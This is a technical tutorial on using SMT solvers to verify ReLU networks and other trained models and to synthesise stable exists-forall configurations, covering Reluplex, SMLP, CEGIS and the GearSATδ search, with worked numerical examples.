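# Checking exists-forall properties of machine-learning models with SMT solvers

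## Trained models as formulas, and what an SMT solver decides

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a formula combining logic and arithmetic has a satisfying assignment, meaning a choice of values for its variables that makes it true. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that avionics engineers use such solvers to prove that individual C functions meet their specifications. A trained machine-learning model is also a fixed calculation on numbers. Once someone has written it as a formula, the same solvers can answer questions about it.

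Some of the most useful questions have an exists-forall form, meaning they ask whether some setting of certain variables makes a condition hold for all values of the others. Design problems often have this form. For example, the designer of a circuit board chooses wire thicknesses and distances before the board is used, and the environment supplies other values while it runs. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) describes a tool that Intel has applied to analog hardware designs, and calls the designer's variables knobs and the environment's variables inputs. The designer wants one setting of the knobs that works for every legal input.

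### Encoding a model

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the preceding layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), R(z) = max(0, z). In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) gives the small example max(0, 2x + 1), whose output is 3 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. After training, the weights and biases are constants, and the network is a single function from numbers to numbers.

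The encoding uses two variables for every unit, z for its sum and h for its output. The sum gives a linear equation, here z = 2x + 1. The ReLU has two linear pieces, so either z ≥ 0 and h = z (the unit is active), or z < 0 and h = 0 (the unit is inactive). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes this as an if-then-else in SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers. For the variables above, it is `(assert (= h (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))`. The encoding involves no approximation, since an assignment satisfies the formula exactly when its values are the ones the network would compute in real-number arithmetic.

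Other models can also be written as formulas. A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests to a leaf that holds the output value, so each leaf becomes an implication such as "if x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ > 1, then y = 4". A random forest needs a set of these implications for each tree and a linear equation that averages the trees' outputs. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) lists convolutions and pooling layers among the operations that linear arithmetic with if-then-else can express. A polynomial model is even easier to write down because it is one equation, but it multiplies variables by each other, so it falls outside linear arithmetic and needs a different procedure that usually takes more computation.

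### An example network

Consider a network with one knob p, which ranges over [0, 10], and seven ReLU units in a single hidden layer:

f(p) = 20[R(p−1.5) − 2R(p−2) + R(p−2.5)] + 6[R(p−5) − R(p−6) − R(p−8) + R(p−9)]

Each unit switches on at one value of p and changes the slope of the graph from there onwards. Up to p = 1.5 all the units are inactive and the output is 0. The first unit then adds a slope of 20, so the graph reaches height 10 at p = 2. The second unit changes the slope to −20, and the third flattens the graph at 0 from p = 2.5, which completes a narrow spike. The remaining four units form a lower and much wider plateau. The graph rises from 0 at p = 5 to 6 at p = 6, stays at that height until p = 8, and falls to 0 at p = 9.

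The second unit, R(p−2), becomes

z₂ = p − 2, and either (z₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = z₂) or (z₂ < 0 and h₂ = 0).

The other six units have the same form apart from the constant. The rest of the formula is the range constraint 0 ≤ p ≤ 10 and the output equation y = 20h₁ − 40h₂ + 20h₃ + 6h₄ − 6h₅ − 6h₆ + 6h₇.

### How the solver searches

An SMT solver combines a Boolean search engine with an arithmetic procedure. The Boolean engine treats each inequality as a true-or-false proposition and looks for truth values that satisfy the formula's logical structure. The arithmetic procedure then checks whether any numbers are consistent with those truth values. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the formula "x ≥ y, and (y > 0 or x > 0), and y ≤ 0". The Boolean engine treats this as "A, and (B or C), and not B" and finds that it holds when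 A is true, B is false and C is true. The arithmetic procedure then checks x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 together and finds a solution, such as x = 1 and y = 0. If there were no solution, it would return an explanation of the conflict, which the Boolean engine would add to the formula as a new constraint before continuing the search.

For the example network, the relevant propositions are whether each of the seven units is active, which allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Only eight of these correspond to any value of p, one for each straight piece of the graph. For example, p is at least 2.5 if the third unit is active and below 1.5 if the first is inactive, so both cannot hold together. Once the arithmetic procedure reports this conflict, the solver can discard all 32 combinations that contain the pair.

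Suppose the designer wants to know whether f(p) ≥ 7 for some p. The designer adds y ≥ 7 to the formula and runs the solver. With the first unit active and the others inactive, the constraints reduce to 1.5 ≤ p < 2 and 20p − 30 ≥ 7, and p = 1.9 satisfies them with an output of 8. The solver returns "satisfiable" with these values. It returns only this one point, although every p from 1.85 to 2.15 is a solution. The designer can check the answer by evaluating the network at p = 1.9.

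A claim about all p needs a detour, because the solver only looks for assignments that make a formula true. "For every p in [0, 10], f(p) ≤ 10" holds exactly when no p in [0, 10] gives f(p) > 10. So one adds the negation, y > 10, and hopes that the solver finds nothing. The eight pieces show why it must fail:

| Range of p | Output y | What y > 10 would require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ p < 1.5 | 0 | impossible |
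| 1.5 ≤ p < 2 | 20p − 30 | p > 2 |
| 2 ≤ p < 2.5 | 50 − 20p | p < 2 |
| 2.5 ≤ p < 5 | 0 | impossible |
| 5 ≤ p < 6 | 6p − 30 | p > 6⅔ |
| 6 ≤ p < 8 | 6 | impossible |
| 8 ≤ p < 9 | 54 − 6p | p < 7⅓ |
| 9 ≤ p ≤ 10 | 0 | impossible |

In every row the requirement contradicts the range. The solver therefore answers "unsatisfiable", which proves the bound for all of the infinitely many values of p. If the designer had asked whether f(p) ≤ 9 instead, the solver would have found a p near 2 that violates it. Urban and Miné describe the same encoding for networks of any depth, with bounds on the inputs, a linear equation and a ReLU constraint for each unit, and the negation of the desired property. A satisfying assignment then gives an input on which the network violates the property.

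### From three neurons to three hundred

Pulina and Tacchella were the first to verify a neural network this way, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). Their network had three hidden neurons and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's position from six joint angles. It used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function that linear arithmetic cannot express, so they covered the curve with boxes and gave the boxes to the solver. If the boxes allow no output outside the safe range, neither does the network. But the boxes may allow an unsafe output that the network never produces, and in that case their program made the boxes smaller and tried again.

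They wanted the predicted position to stay within 0.35 metres of zero, as it did in all the training data. The tightest bound they could prove was 0.575 metres, and at 0.55 the program found joint angles for which the network actually exceeded the limit, even though its average error would have been acceptable in practice. More precise checks also took much longer. The solver needed 0.13 seconds for the same check with boxes of width 0.5, about 30 seconds with width 0.05, and about 27 hours with width 0.005. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) later compared the SMT solvers then available on such problems, using networks that had at most 20 hidden neurons, according to Urban and Miné.

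ReLU networks need no boxes, but they require case splits. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz and colleagues found that general-purpose solvers often came close to this worst case. Their own solver, Reluplex, puts off the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that starts from an assignment violating some of them and repairs one violation after another. Reluplex repairs ReLU constraints in the same way. It lets a unit's variables z and h temporarily violate h = max(0, z), then changes one of them to restore the equation, which may violate another constraint that needs repair in turn. It splits a unit into the active and the inactive case only after repairing that unit five times.

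The solver also tightens the upper and lower bounds of the variables during the search. If the bounds show that a unit's sum is always positive, the unit is active in every possible solution and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active.

The Reluplex paper reports tests on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The networks were candidates to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those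 tests did not show how it behaves between the tested points.

Katz and colleagues first compared the solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Part of the gap arose because the SMT solvers used exact arithmetic, while Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but introduces rounding errors. Reluplex's safeguards limit these errors but do not rule them out.

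The real safety properties took longer. One is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the property applied to, in just under eight hours in total. Another property, about distant and slow aircraft, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. A third property failed. Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, a discrepancy that simulations had also shown. These figures are from 2017, and later verifiers such as Marabou and NeuralSAT (*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, 2024) have improved on them.

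How hard a network is to check depends on its shape as well as its size. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) observed in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for the solver than networks with a few wide ones.

### One quantifier and two

"There exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀) are quantifiers. The variables in a solver's formula are in effect all existential, because the solver searches for values for all of them. The negation of a purely universal claim, such as f(p) ≤ 10 above, is existential, so the solver can check the claim by searching for a counterexample. One solver call decides each of these existential questions, though they are hard in the worst case. For ReLU networks they are NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

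Brauße and colleagues classify engineering tasks by which variables are knobs and which are inputs. In verification all variables are inputs, in optimisation all are knobs, and in synthesis some are knobs and the rest inputs. Synthesis therefore needs both quantifiers, and their order matters. "For every input there is a knob setting that works" lets the setting change with the input, while "there is a knob setting that works for every input" requires a single setting, chosen in advance.

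A small extension of the example shows where the solver's usual method fails. Let x be an input, a demand that the environment can set anywhere between 0 and 5, and suppose we want a p such that f(p) ≥ x for every such x. p = 7 works, since f(7) = 6. But given f(p) ≥ x with both variables free, the solver may return p = 0 and x = 0, even though p = 0 fails for every other x. Given the negation, f(p) < x, it may return p = 0 and x = 1, which shows only that p = 0 does not work.

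If the demand rises to 12, the correct answer becomes no, because f never exceeds 10. Both formulas are still satisfiable, by the same values as before. The two solver calls therefore give the same results whether the true answer is yes or no, so they cannot decide the question. Negating the whole statement does not help either, because "there is a p such that for all x" becomes "for all p there is an x", which still mixes the quantifiers.

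The difficulty disappears when p is fixed. With p = 7 and demands up to 5, the negation is x > 6, which is unsatisfiable, so a single call confirms that p = 7 works. But p has infinitely many values, and the failure of p = 0 by itself rules out only p = 0.

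## The exists-forall query and the stability region

A designer may choose p = 7, but a physical device rarely runs at exactly the chosen value. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020), in *Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks*, describe this problem for analog circuits. The value applied to a pin and the value the circuit samples always have some error, and the two errors need not cancel out. They therefore accept a configuration only if the required condition holds at every point of a stability region around it.

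Requiring the condition to hold throughout the stability region can change the answer. When the condition was f(p) ≥ 7, the solver returned p = 1.9. If the device actually runs at 1.8, the output is 6 and the condition fails. Choosing p = 2 is better because f stays at or above 7 from 1.85 to 2.15, which allows errors of up to 0.15. If the errors can reach 0.2, no configuration works for this threshold, because the region would be 0.4 wide and the only stretch of the graph at or above 7 is 0.3 wide.

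### The formula

The general question is whether the following formula is true, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies":

∃p [ η(p) ∧ ∀p′ ∀x ∀y ( θ(p, p′) ∧ M(p′, x) = y → ( α(p′, x) → β(p′, x, y) ) ) ]

In words, there is a configuration p satisfying η such that, for every perturbed configuration p′ in its stability region and every input x, β holds whenever α does. Here y is the output that the model M computes from p′ and x. Each of p, p′, x and y may stand for several variables.

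The constraint η (eta) limits what the designer may choose. It can be a range for each knob or a rule that links several, such as "the gap between two wires must be at least twice their thickness". The relation θ (theta) defines the stability region, usually as all p′ within a radius r of p. The assumption α (alpha) describes the circumstances in which the device has to work, and can involve knobs and inputs. The guarantee β (beta) is the condition the designer wants, and can also involve the output. Brauße and colleagues compare α and β to assume-guarantee reasoning, in which a component must meet its guarantee only where the assumption holds.

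Nobody chooses the output y, but the formula quantifies over it because the encoding has a separate variable for the output, as it does for every hidden unit. The model computes exactly one y from each p′ and x, so "every y that equals the model's output" refers to a single number. M can be any model the solver can handle, and the current version of SMLP, by Brauße and colleagues, also accepts explicit polynomial expressions in place of a trained model.

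For the example network, η is 0 ≤ p ≤ 10, θ is |p − p′| ≤ r, and β is y ≥ T for some threshold T. There are no inputs, and α is "true". An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. A configuration p therefore fails exactly when it has a counterexample, which is a p′ in its region and an x that together satisfy α and violate β.

Brauße and colleagues call this class of formulas the reflexively guarded exists-forall fragment, or GEAR. A formula belongs to it if it has the form

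∃p [ η(p) ∧ ∀p′ ( θ(p, p′) → ∀x ψ(p′, x) ) ]

where η, θ and ψ contain no quantifiers and θ is reflexive, meaning that θ(p, p) holds for every p. Here ψ (psi) stands for everything else, namely the model, the assumption and the guarantee, and x includes the output variable.

Reflexivity puts every configuration inside its own stability region. The search procedure depends on this because it looks for candidates only among configurations that themselves meet the condition for at least one input. If θ instead allowed only perturbations that raise p by between 1 and 2, p = 5 would pass with the threshold at 6, because the network outputs 6 everywhere from 6 to 7. A search that skipped p = 5 because f(5) = 0 would miss this solution. Apart from reflexivity, the procedure needs no special property of θ to give correct answers.

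Any exists-forall formula fits this fragment, because θ can be equality (p′ = p), which shrinks the stability region to a point. One can also treat an input as a knob by adding a copy of it to p and letting θ place no limit on how far that copy may move. The perturbations of the copy then cover all its values, which is what "for all x" means. Brauße and colleagues used this form in their experiments, so that their program handled knobs and inputs in the same way.

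### Three related questions

Plain verification checks an already chosen configuration, without perturbation, in one solver call. Adding a stability region around the chosen value keeps the same kind of question, because p′ is universally quantified, like x.

In plain synthesis, the designer lets the solver find p and assumes that the device will run at exactly that value. If the model has inputs, this already requires both quantifiers. The example network has no inputs, so one solver call is enough, as in the search for f(p) ≥ 7. With a stability region, the specification must hold at every p′ around p. Brauße and colleagues remark that stability therefore introduces the second quantifier even when a model has only knobs.

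Local robustness looks more like stability, because it also involves a region around a point. A classifier, which assigns each input to a class, is locally robust around a particular input x₀ if it assigns all nearby inputs to the same class:

∀x′ ( ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ r → class(x′) = class(x₀) )

The double bars stand for a distance. Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, can check this property. Here the user supplies the centre x₀, such as a photograph, and the perturbation changes an input. In the stability question, the perturbation changes the knobs, the inputs range over all their legal values, and the solver has to find the centre.

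### One configuration for all inputs

The order of the quantifiers usually matters. It made no difference in the earlier example, where f(p) had to meet a demand x, because a configuration that meets the highest demand meets all the others. Suppose instead that the output is the distance between a knob p and an input x, y = |p − x|, which a network can compute with two units as R(p−x) + R(x−p). For example, p could be the tuning of a receiver and x the frequency of the sender. The input ranges from 0 to 10, and the designer wants y ≤ 1.

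For each input x, the configuration p = x works. But no single configuration works for all inputs, because every p is at least 5 away from either 0 or 10. A device could therefore meet the requirement only by measuring x and adjusting p during use.

If the input ranges only from 4.5 to 5.5, every p in that interval works. A stability region narrows the choice. With a radius of 0.2, p can be anything from 4.7 to 5.3. With a radius of 0.5, only p = 5 works, and with any larger radius, no p does.

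The Intel data in the 2020 paper describe channels to a peripheral device, each divided into eight bytes. Brauße and colleagues looked for stable configurations for each byte and for ones that several bytes could share. In one data set for receivers, they found at least one stable configuration for every byte, but in one of the two channels, none of the configurations they had found for the other seven bytes was safe for byte 1. They stopped at 100 configurations per byte, so a shared configuration may still exist, but the result shows that finding one can be much harder than finding a stable configuration for each byte.

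### A configuration that works only without perturbation

In the user manual for SMLP, Brauße and colleagues illustrate stability with a small function of one knob and one input:

- y = 0 if p ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0
- y = x if x > 0
- y = p otherwise, that is, if p > 0 and x ≤ 0

The assumption α restricts x to the interval from −1 to 0, and the guarantee β is y ≤ 0. Without α, no knob setting would satisfy β, because a positive input produces a positive output under every setting.

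When p = 0, the output is 0 for every legal input, so this configuration passes if there is no perturbation. With a radius of 0.01, the region contains p′ = 0.01, for which the output is 0.01 at every legal input, so the guarantee fails. The same happens for any positive radius, because the region always contains some positive p′.

p = −1 passes without perturbation as well, and here the stability region can be much larger. With a radius of 1 it runs from −2 to 0, and the output is 0 throughout. With a radius of 1.01 it includes p′ = 0.01 and the configuration fails. In general, p passes with radius r exactly when p + r ≤ 0.

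Without perturbation, p = −1 and p = 0 both satisfy the formula, so a solver may return either. Solvers often return values on the boundary of what the constraints allow, so a search that ignores perturbation can easily end at a point like p = 0.

### The size and shape of the region

The radius can be absolute (the same wherever the centre lies) or relative (a fraction of the centre's value). Brauße and colleagues needed both at Intel. For most of the knobs they used a relative radius of 10%, because the sampling error of analog equipment can depend on the intended value. For a knob that counted clock ticks they used an absolute radius of five ticks.

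The choice can decide which configurations pass. Take the example network with the threshold at 6:

| Stability region | Around p = 2 | Lowest output there | Around p = 7 | Lowest output there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, r = 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 6 |
| Relative, 10% | 1.8 to 2.2 | 6 | 6.3 to 7.7 | 6 |
| Relative, 5% | 1.9 to 2.1 | 8 | 6.65 to 7.35 | 6 |

With the absolute radius, the spike at p = 2 is unusable, which leaves only the plateau. With a 10% radius, both configurations narrowly pass. With a 5% radius, the spike gives the better guaranteed output. The right radius depends on how the actual device's errors behave, which the solver cannot determine.

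With a relative radius, the stability region of p = 0 contains only p = 0, because any percentage of 0 is 0. In the manual's example, this configuration would pass with a relative radius of 10% or even 90%, although the smallest disturbance can break it. A designer who expects errors near zero needs an absolute radius.

Relative regions are also asymmetric. With a 10% tolerance, the region of p = 10 runs from 9 to 11 and contains 9, but the region of p = 9 runs from 8.1 to 9.9 and does not contain 10. GEAR formulas allow this because they require θ to be reflexive but do not require it to be symmetric. As a result, the set of configurations whose regions contain a given counterexample differs from the region around that counterexample.

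With several knobs, SMLP lets the user specify an absolute or a relative radius for each. The region is then a box, the product of one interval per knob. A box suits the solver because each interval is a linear constraint, such as −0.2 ≤ p₁′ − p₁ ≤ 0.2, whereas a round region would involve squared differences and make the formula nonlinear. The box includes its corners, where every knob is off by its full radius, so it is a cautious choice if the errors are independent and rarely large together.

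The region can also have other shapes. In *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization*, Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin allow any reflexive relation that a quantifier-free formula can define. For example, if the same manufacturing step determines the thickness of two wires, their errors will be similar, and a constraint can require the two errors to differ by at most 0.01. This removes most of the box, so configurations that fail in the corners may then pass.

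Inputs have no radius because the formula already covers all their legal values. If an input can fall outside its nominal range, the designer has to widen that range in α.

### Limits on the choice and limits on the device

The constraint η applies only to the centre p, while α applies to the perturbed point p′. A designer who wants to limit a knob therefore has to decide whether to put the limit in η or in α.

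Suppose the example network has a threshold of 6 and a radius of 1, and a rule requires p to be at least 6. The designer considers p = 6, whose region runs from 5 to 7. If the rule appears only in η, the solver checks the whole region and finds, for instance, p′ = 5.5 with an output of 3, so p = 6 fails. Only p = 7 passes. If the designer also puts the rule in α, the solver ignores everything below 6. The rest of the region lies on the plateau, so every centre from 6 to 7 passes.

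Both answers can be right. If a mechanical stop prevents the device from running below 6, points below 6 will never occur and leaving them out is correct. If the rule is only a guideline for choosing the setting, errors can still take the device below 6, and with the rule in α the solver would accept a configuration that fails in use. In *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques*, Brauße and colleagues clip the region in the same way as α does, defining the value of a configuration as the lowest output at those points of its region that lie in the legal set.

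A designer may restrict a knob to a grid of standard values, because shops sell resistors of 100 ohms and 150 ohms but not of 103 ohms. The grid limits only the centre. The perturbed value may lie between grid points, since a resistor sold as 100 ohms can measure 103. In the manual, Brauße and colleagues include a run in which the solver reports a counterexample with a knob value that is not on the grid. That value is a possible perturbation of a permitted setting, so it is not an error in the tool. Whole-number knobs are different because their perturbed values must also be whole numbers, so a tolerance of five clock ticks in either direction gives eleven values to check.

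### Contradictory constraints

An implication is vacuously true when its left side is false. Suppose the manual's example also assumes x ≥ 5, perhaps because someone entered the limit in the wrong unit. No input is both at most 0 and at least 5, so α is never true. The formula then holds for every p and any β, even y ≤ −1000, so the solver reports success for a device that has no legal inputs.

If η is contradictory, by contrast, no p satisfies it, so the solver reports that no stable configuration exists. The designer might conclude that the model cannot meet the requirement and then lower the threshold, but this will not help.

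The SMLP manual therefore describes two consistency checks in addition to the main query. The first checks whether any values satisfy both η and α, and the second checks whether any values satisfy η, α and the model's formula together. Each check takes one solver call and little computation compared with the search for a stable configuration.

Even if the constraints are consistent overall, a particular configuration can pass vacuously. Suppose that, in the example network with a threshold of 6 and the assumption p ≥ 6, η allows any p from 0 to 10. The constraints are consistent, since p = 7 satisfies both. With a radius of 0.5, the region around p = 3 runs from 2.5 to 3.5 and contains no point that satisfies α, so there is nothing to check and p = 3 passes, although f(3) = 0. Requiring the centre to satisfy the assumption for at least one input prevents this. In this example, the designer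 can add p ≥ 6 to η.

### Four ways to use the formula

SMLP has four modes that use the formula without optimising. They differ in whether the user supplies the values of the knobs and inputs, the solver searches for them, or the condition must hold for all values. In every mode, p′ ranges over the stability region. The last column gives the answers for the manual's function with a radius of 1 and the condition y ≤ 0, this time with inputs from −1 to 1.

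| Mode | Knobs p | Inputs x | Quantifiers | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify | supplied | supplied | ∀p′ ∀y | yes for p = −1 and x = −0.5 |
| Query | searched | searched | ∃p ∃x ∀p′ ∀y | yes, for instance p = −1 and x = −0.5 |
| Verify | supplied | all legal values | ∀p′ ∀x ∀y | no for p = −1, since x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5 |
| Synthesize | searched | all legal values | ∃p ∀p′ ∀x ∀y | no, since any positive x gives a positive y |

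The query mode is the easiest to misread. A positive answer means that the condition holds around some configuration for one particular input, but doesn't show whether it holds for other inputs. This is useful for exploring a model. For example, Brauße and colleagues describe queries with a relaxed version of β, which a designer can use to learn whether a weaker guarantee can be achieved anywhere. But a designer who mistook the answer in the table for a synthesis result would build a device that fails for half of its inputs.

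The query mode is also more exposed to vacuous truth. The implication is true for any illegal input. This does no harm when the condition must hold for all x, because the legal inputs must still satisfy it. But when the solver may choose x, a single illegal input is enough to satisfy the implication, so one must also require the values the solver returns to satisfy α.

In the verify mode, setting θ to equality gives plain verification. A designer can use this mode to check a configuration from elsewhere, such as an engineer's experience or an earlier product. If the check fails, the counterexample is a perturbed setting and an input, which the designer can try on the model or in the laboratory.

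### Other meanings of "stable"

Work on verifying neural networks uses the word "stable" in two other ways. In some verifiers, a neuron is stable if it is active for all the inputs under consideration, or inactive for all of them, so that it needs no case split. Stable neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable configuration. Between p = 3 and p = 4, all seven units of the example network are stable in this sense, but the output is 0, so p = 3.5 is not a stable configuration for any positive threshold. Conversely, p = 2 is a stable configuration for T = 7 and a radius of 0.15, although the second unit switches on in the middle of the region around p = 2.

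The definition of a stable configuration does not involve time, unlike stability in control theory. There, an equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if a system that starts close to it stays close to it, which engineers can prove with an energy-like quantity called a Lyapunov function.

Both ideas can still apply to the same problem. For example, a system might multiply its state by a positive knob p at every step. The state shrinks towards 0 if p is below 1 and grows without limit if p is above 1, so the equilibrium at 0 is stable in Lyapunov's sense when p = 0.9. If the state is required to shrink to 0, p = 0.9 is also a stable configuration for a radius of 0.05, but not for a radius of 0.2, because the region then includes p′ = 1.1.

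## Counterexample-driven search for a stable configuration

A search that discards failed configurations one at a time may never end, so each failure has to rule out many other configurations.

### Propose, check and learn

Researchers who generate programs automatically face the same problem. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a method in which a programmer writes a partial program, called a sketch, and a synthesizer fills in the low-level details. Course slides from the University of Washington describe program synthesis as finding a program P that meets the specification φ on every input x, written ∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x)).

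Solar-Lezama's synthesizer uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a loop between two components. The first proposes a program that is correct on a finite list of example inputs. The second, a checker, searches for an input on which the program fails. If the checker finds one, the synthesizer adds it to the list and repeats the loop. If it finds none, the program is finished.

Suppose the sketch is c·x + d, and the result has to equal 3(x + 2) for every x. The list of counterexamples is empty at first, so the synthesizer may propose c = 0 and d = 0. The checker finds that this fails at x = 0, where the output should be 6, so d must be 6. The next proposal, c = 0 and d = 6, fails at x = 1, where the output should be 9, so c + d must be 9. Only c = 3 and d = 6 meet both conditions, and the checker finds no further counterexample, so two inputs were enough to find a program that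 is correct for every x.

The loop works well when each counterexample applies to every candidate. *Program Synthesis*, a research group's overview of its project, reports that a single input eliminates about 90% of incorrect candidates. It also describes a less favourable case, multithreaded programs, where the counterexample is a schedule, the order in which the threads' statements run. A schedule may include statements that only some candidates contain, and then it eliminates none of the others.

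The same loop can handle the example network when f(p) has to meet every demand x between 0 and 5. The candidate p = 0 fails at x = 1, so the solver adds the requirement f(p) ≥ 1, which excludes every p on the flat parts of the graph where f(p) = 0. If the next candidate is p = 5.5, with an output of 3, it fails at x = 4, and the solver adds f(p) ≥ 4. A third candidate, p = 7, passes.

### How SMT solvers treat quantifiers

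Many SMT solvers also accept formulas that contain "for all", so a designer could submit the whole exists-forall query. Over a finite domain, "for all" abbreviates a conjunction with one instance for each value, as Janota (2025) explains in the talk *Machine Learning for Quantifiers*. A solver often needs only a few of these instances. In one of Janota's examples, three true-or-false variables give eight instances, and two of them already contradict each other.

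Over an infinite domain, the solver has to add instances gradually. It solves the instances it has so far as a quantifier-free formula. If this formula is unsatisfiable, so is the original. Otherwise, the solver adds more instances. Janota illustrates this with a function g on the whole numbers for which g(0) > g(3), while g(x) < g(x + 1) for all x. The instances for x = 0, 1 and 2 give g(0) < g(1) < g(2) < g(3), which contradicts the first condition.

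Pattern-based instantiation, one of several ways solvers choose instances, uses expressions that already occur in the formula. Here g(0) occurs, so the solver tries x = 0. That instance contains g(1), so the solver tries x = 1, and so on. The method needs function symbols to match, and a neural network's encoding has few of them because it consists of sums and comparisons.

Model-based instantiation starts from an assignment that satisfies the quantifier-free part and checks whether the universal claim holds under it. If some value violates the claim, the solver uses that value for the next instance. Counterexample-guided instantiation also starts from a violation, but it can turn the violating value into an expression. Suppose the question is whether some number p is at least as large as every number x. With values alone, p = 0 fails at x = 1, p = 1 fails at x = 2, and the search never ends.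 With the expression x = p + 1, the instance is the contradiction p ≥ p + 1, so the solver can answer "no" immediately.

Janota gives a similar example with Boolean variables. It has n existential variables and n universal ones, and requires at least one existential variable to equal its universal partner. A solver that replaces the universal variables with constants needs all 2ⁿ instances to refute this, but one instance is enough if the solver replaces each universal variable with the negation of its partner. To find functions like this negation, Janota has trained decision trees on the counterexamples from earlier rounds.

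A solver can also try quantifier elimination, which rewrites a quantified formula as an equivalent one without quantifiers. This is always possible for linear arithmetic over the real numbers, but the resulting formula can be enormous.

Brauße and colleagues tried general-purpose solvers on the Intel problems in 2020. They wrote the search for a stable configuration as a single quantified formula and gave it to Z3 (version 4.8.8) and CVC4 (version 1.7). Neither solved any of the problems, although Z3 includes several procedures for quantifier elimination. The networks had only 14 units in the first hidden layer and 7 in the second, but 21 ReLU units allow about two million combinations of active and inactive units.

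Newer solvers may do better. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020) released one of the quantified formulas online with their data, so others can repeat the test. In 2024, Brauße and colleagues reported successful runs with cvc5 (the successor to CVC4), Z3, Yices, MathSAT and ksmt, but they used these solvers only for quantifier-free calls. The 2020 failures involved two particular solver versions, so they do not show that general methods cannot solve such formulas.

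### The steps of GearSATδ

GearSATδ, the procedure that Brauße and colleagues developed for these problems, keeps the quantifiers out of the solver. It takes the constraint η on the knobs, the radius r of the stability region, the required condition and a small tolerance δ. It then repeats three steps:

1. **Find a candidate.** The solver looks for a configuration c that satisfies η and all the lemmas so far, and that meets the condition at c itself for at least one input. If there is none, the procedure answers "no".
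2. **Look for a counterexample.** With c fixed, the solver looks for a point d within distance r of c, and an input, for which the condition fails. If there is none, c is stable and the procedure returns it.
3. **Learn a lemma.** The procedure adds the constraint ‖p − d‖ > r + δ and goes back to step 1.

For the example network, the solver searches for a p with f(p) ≥ T in step 1 and for a p′ in the region with f(p′) < T in step 2, so both queries are purely existential.

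The lemma follows from the definition of stability. Every configuration within distance r of d has d in its stability region, so if the condition fails at d, none of these configurations can be stable. The original procedure, GearSAT, excludes exactly this set. GearSATδ also excludes a margin of width δ around it, which makes the search terminate but can remove a few stable configurations.

Suppose the model has inputs, as in the receiver example, where the output |p − x| must be at most 1. Let x range from 4.5 to 5.5 and let the radius be 0.2. The solver may propose p = 4, because the output is 0.5 at x = 4.5. It then finds a counterexample at p′ = 4.2 and x = 5.5, where the output is 1.3. With δ = 0.05, the lemma excludes every p from 3.95 to 4.45. The lemma does not include the input 5.5, because one failing input is enough to rule out the point 4.2.

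With a relative radius, too, the procedure must exclude the configurations whose regions contain the counterexample d. If the tolerance is 10% and d = 1.8, these are the values of p for which |p − 1.8| ≤ 0.1p, or roughly 1.64 to 2. In 2022, Brauße and colleagues defined the margin δ for regions of any shape. The lemma then excludes every configuration within δ of one whose region contains d. With δ = 0.1, the excluded interval is about 1.54 to 2.1.

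### A search that ends in "yes"

This search on the example network uses a radius of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 and a threshold of 5. The initial candidates are the inputs where the output is at least 5, which lie between 1.75 and 2.25, on the spike, and between about 5.83 and 8.17, on and around the plateau. The solver may return any of them, so the following table shows one possible run.

| Round | Possible candidates | Candidate returned | Counterexample | Excluded by the lemma |
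|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 to 2.25 and 5.83 to 8.17 | 2 (output 10) | 1.5 (output 0) | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 2 | above 2.1 to 2.25 and 5.83 to 8.17 | 2.2 (output 6) | 2.7 (output 0) | 2.1 to 3.3 |
| 3 | 5.83 to 8.17 | 7 (output 6) | none | |

In the first round, the solver proposes the top of the spike, whose stability region runs from 1.5 to 2.5. The output at 1.5 is 0, so this point is a counterexample, and the resulting lemma requires p to be more than 0.6 away from it. The second candidate comes from the short piece of the spike that remains. It fails at 2.7, and the second lemma excludes the rest of the spike. The third candidate is p = 7. The output is 6 throughout its region, from 6.5 to 7.5, so the solver finds no counterexample and the procedure returns p = 7. The run takes six solver calls, two per round.

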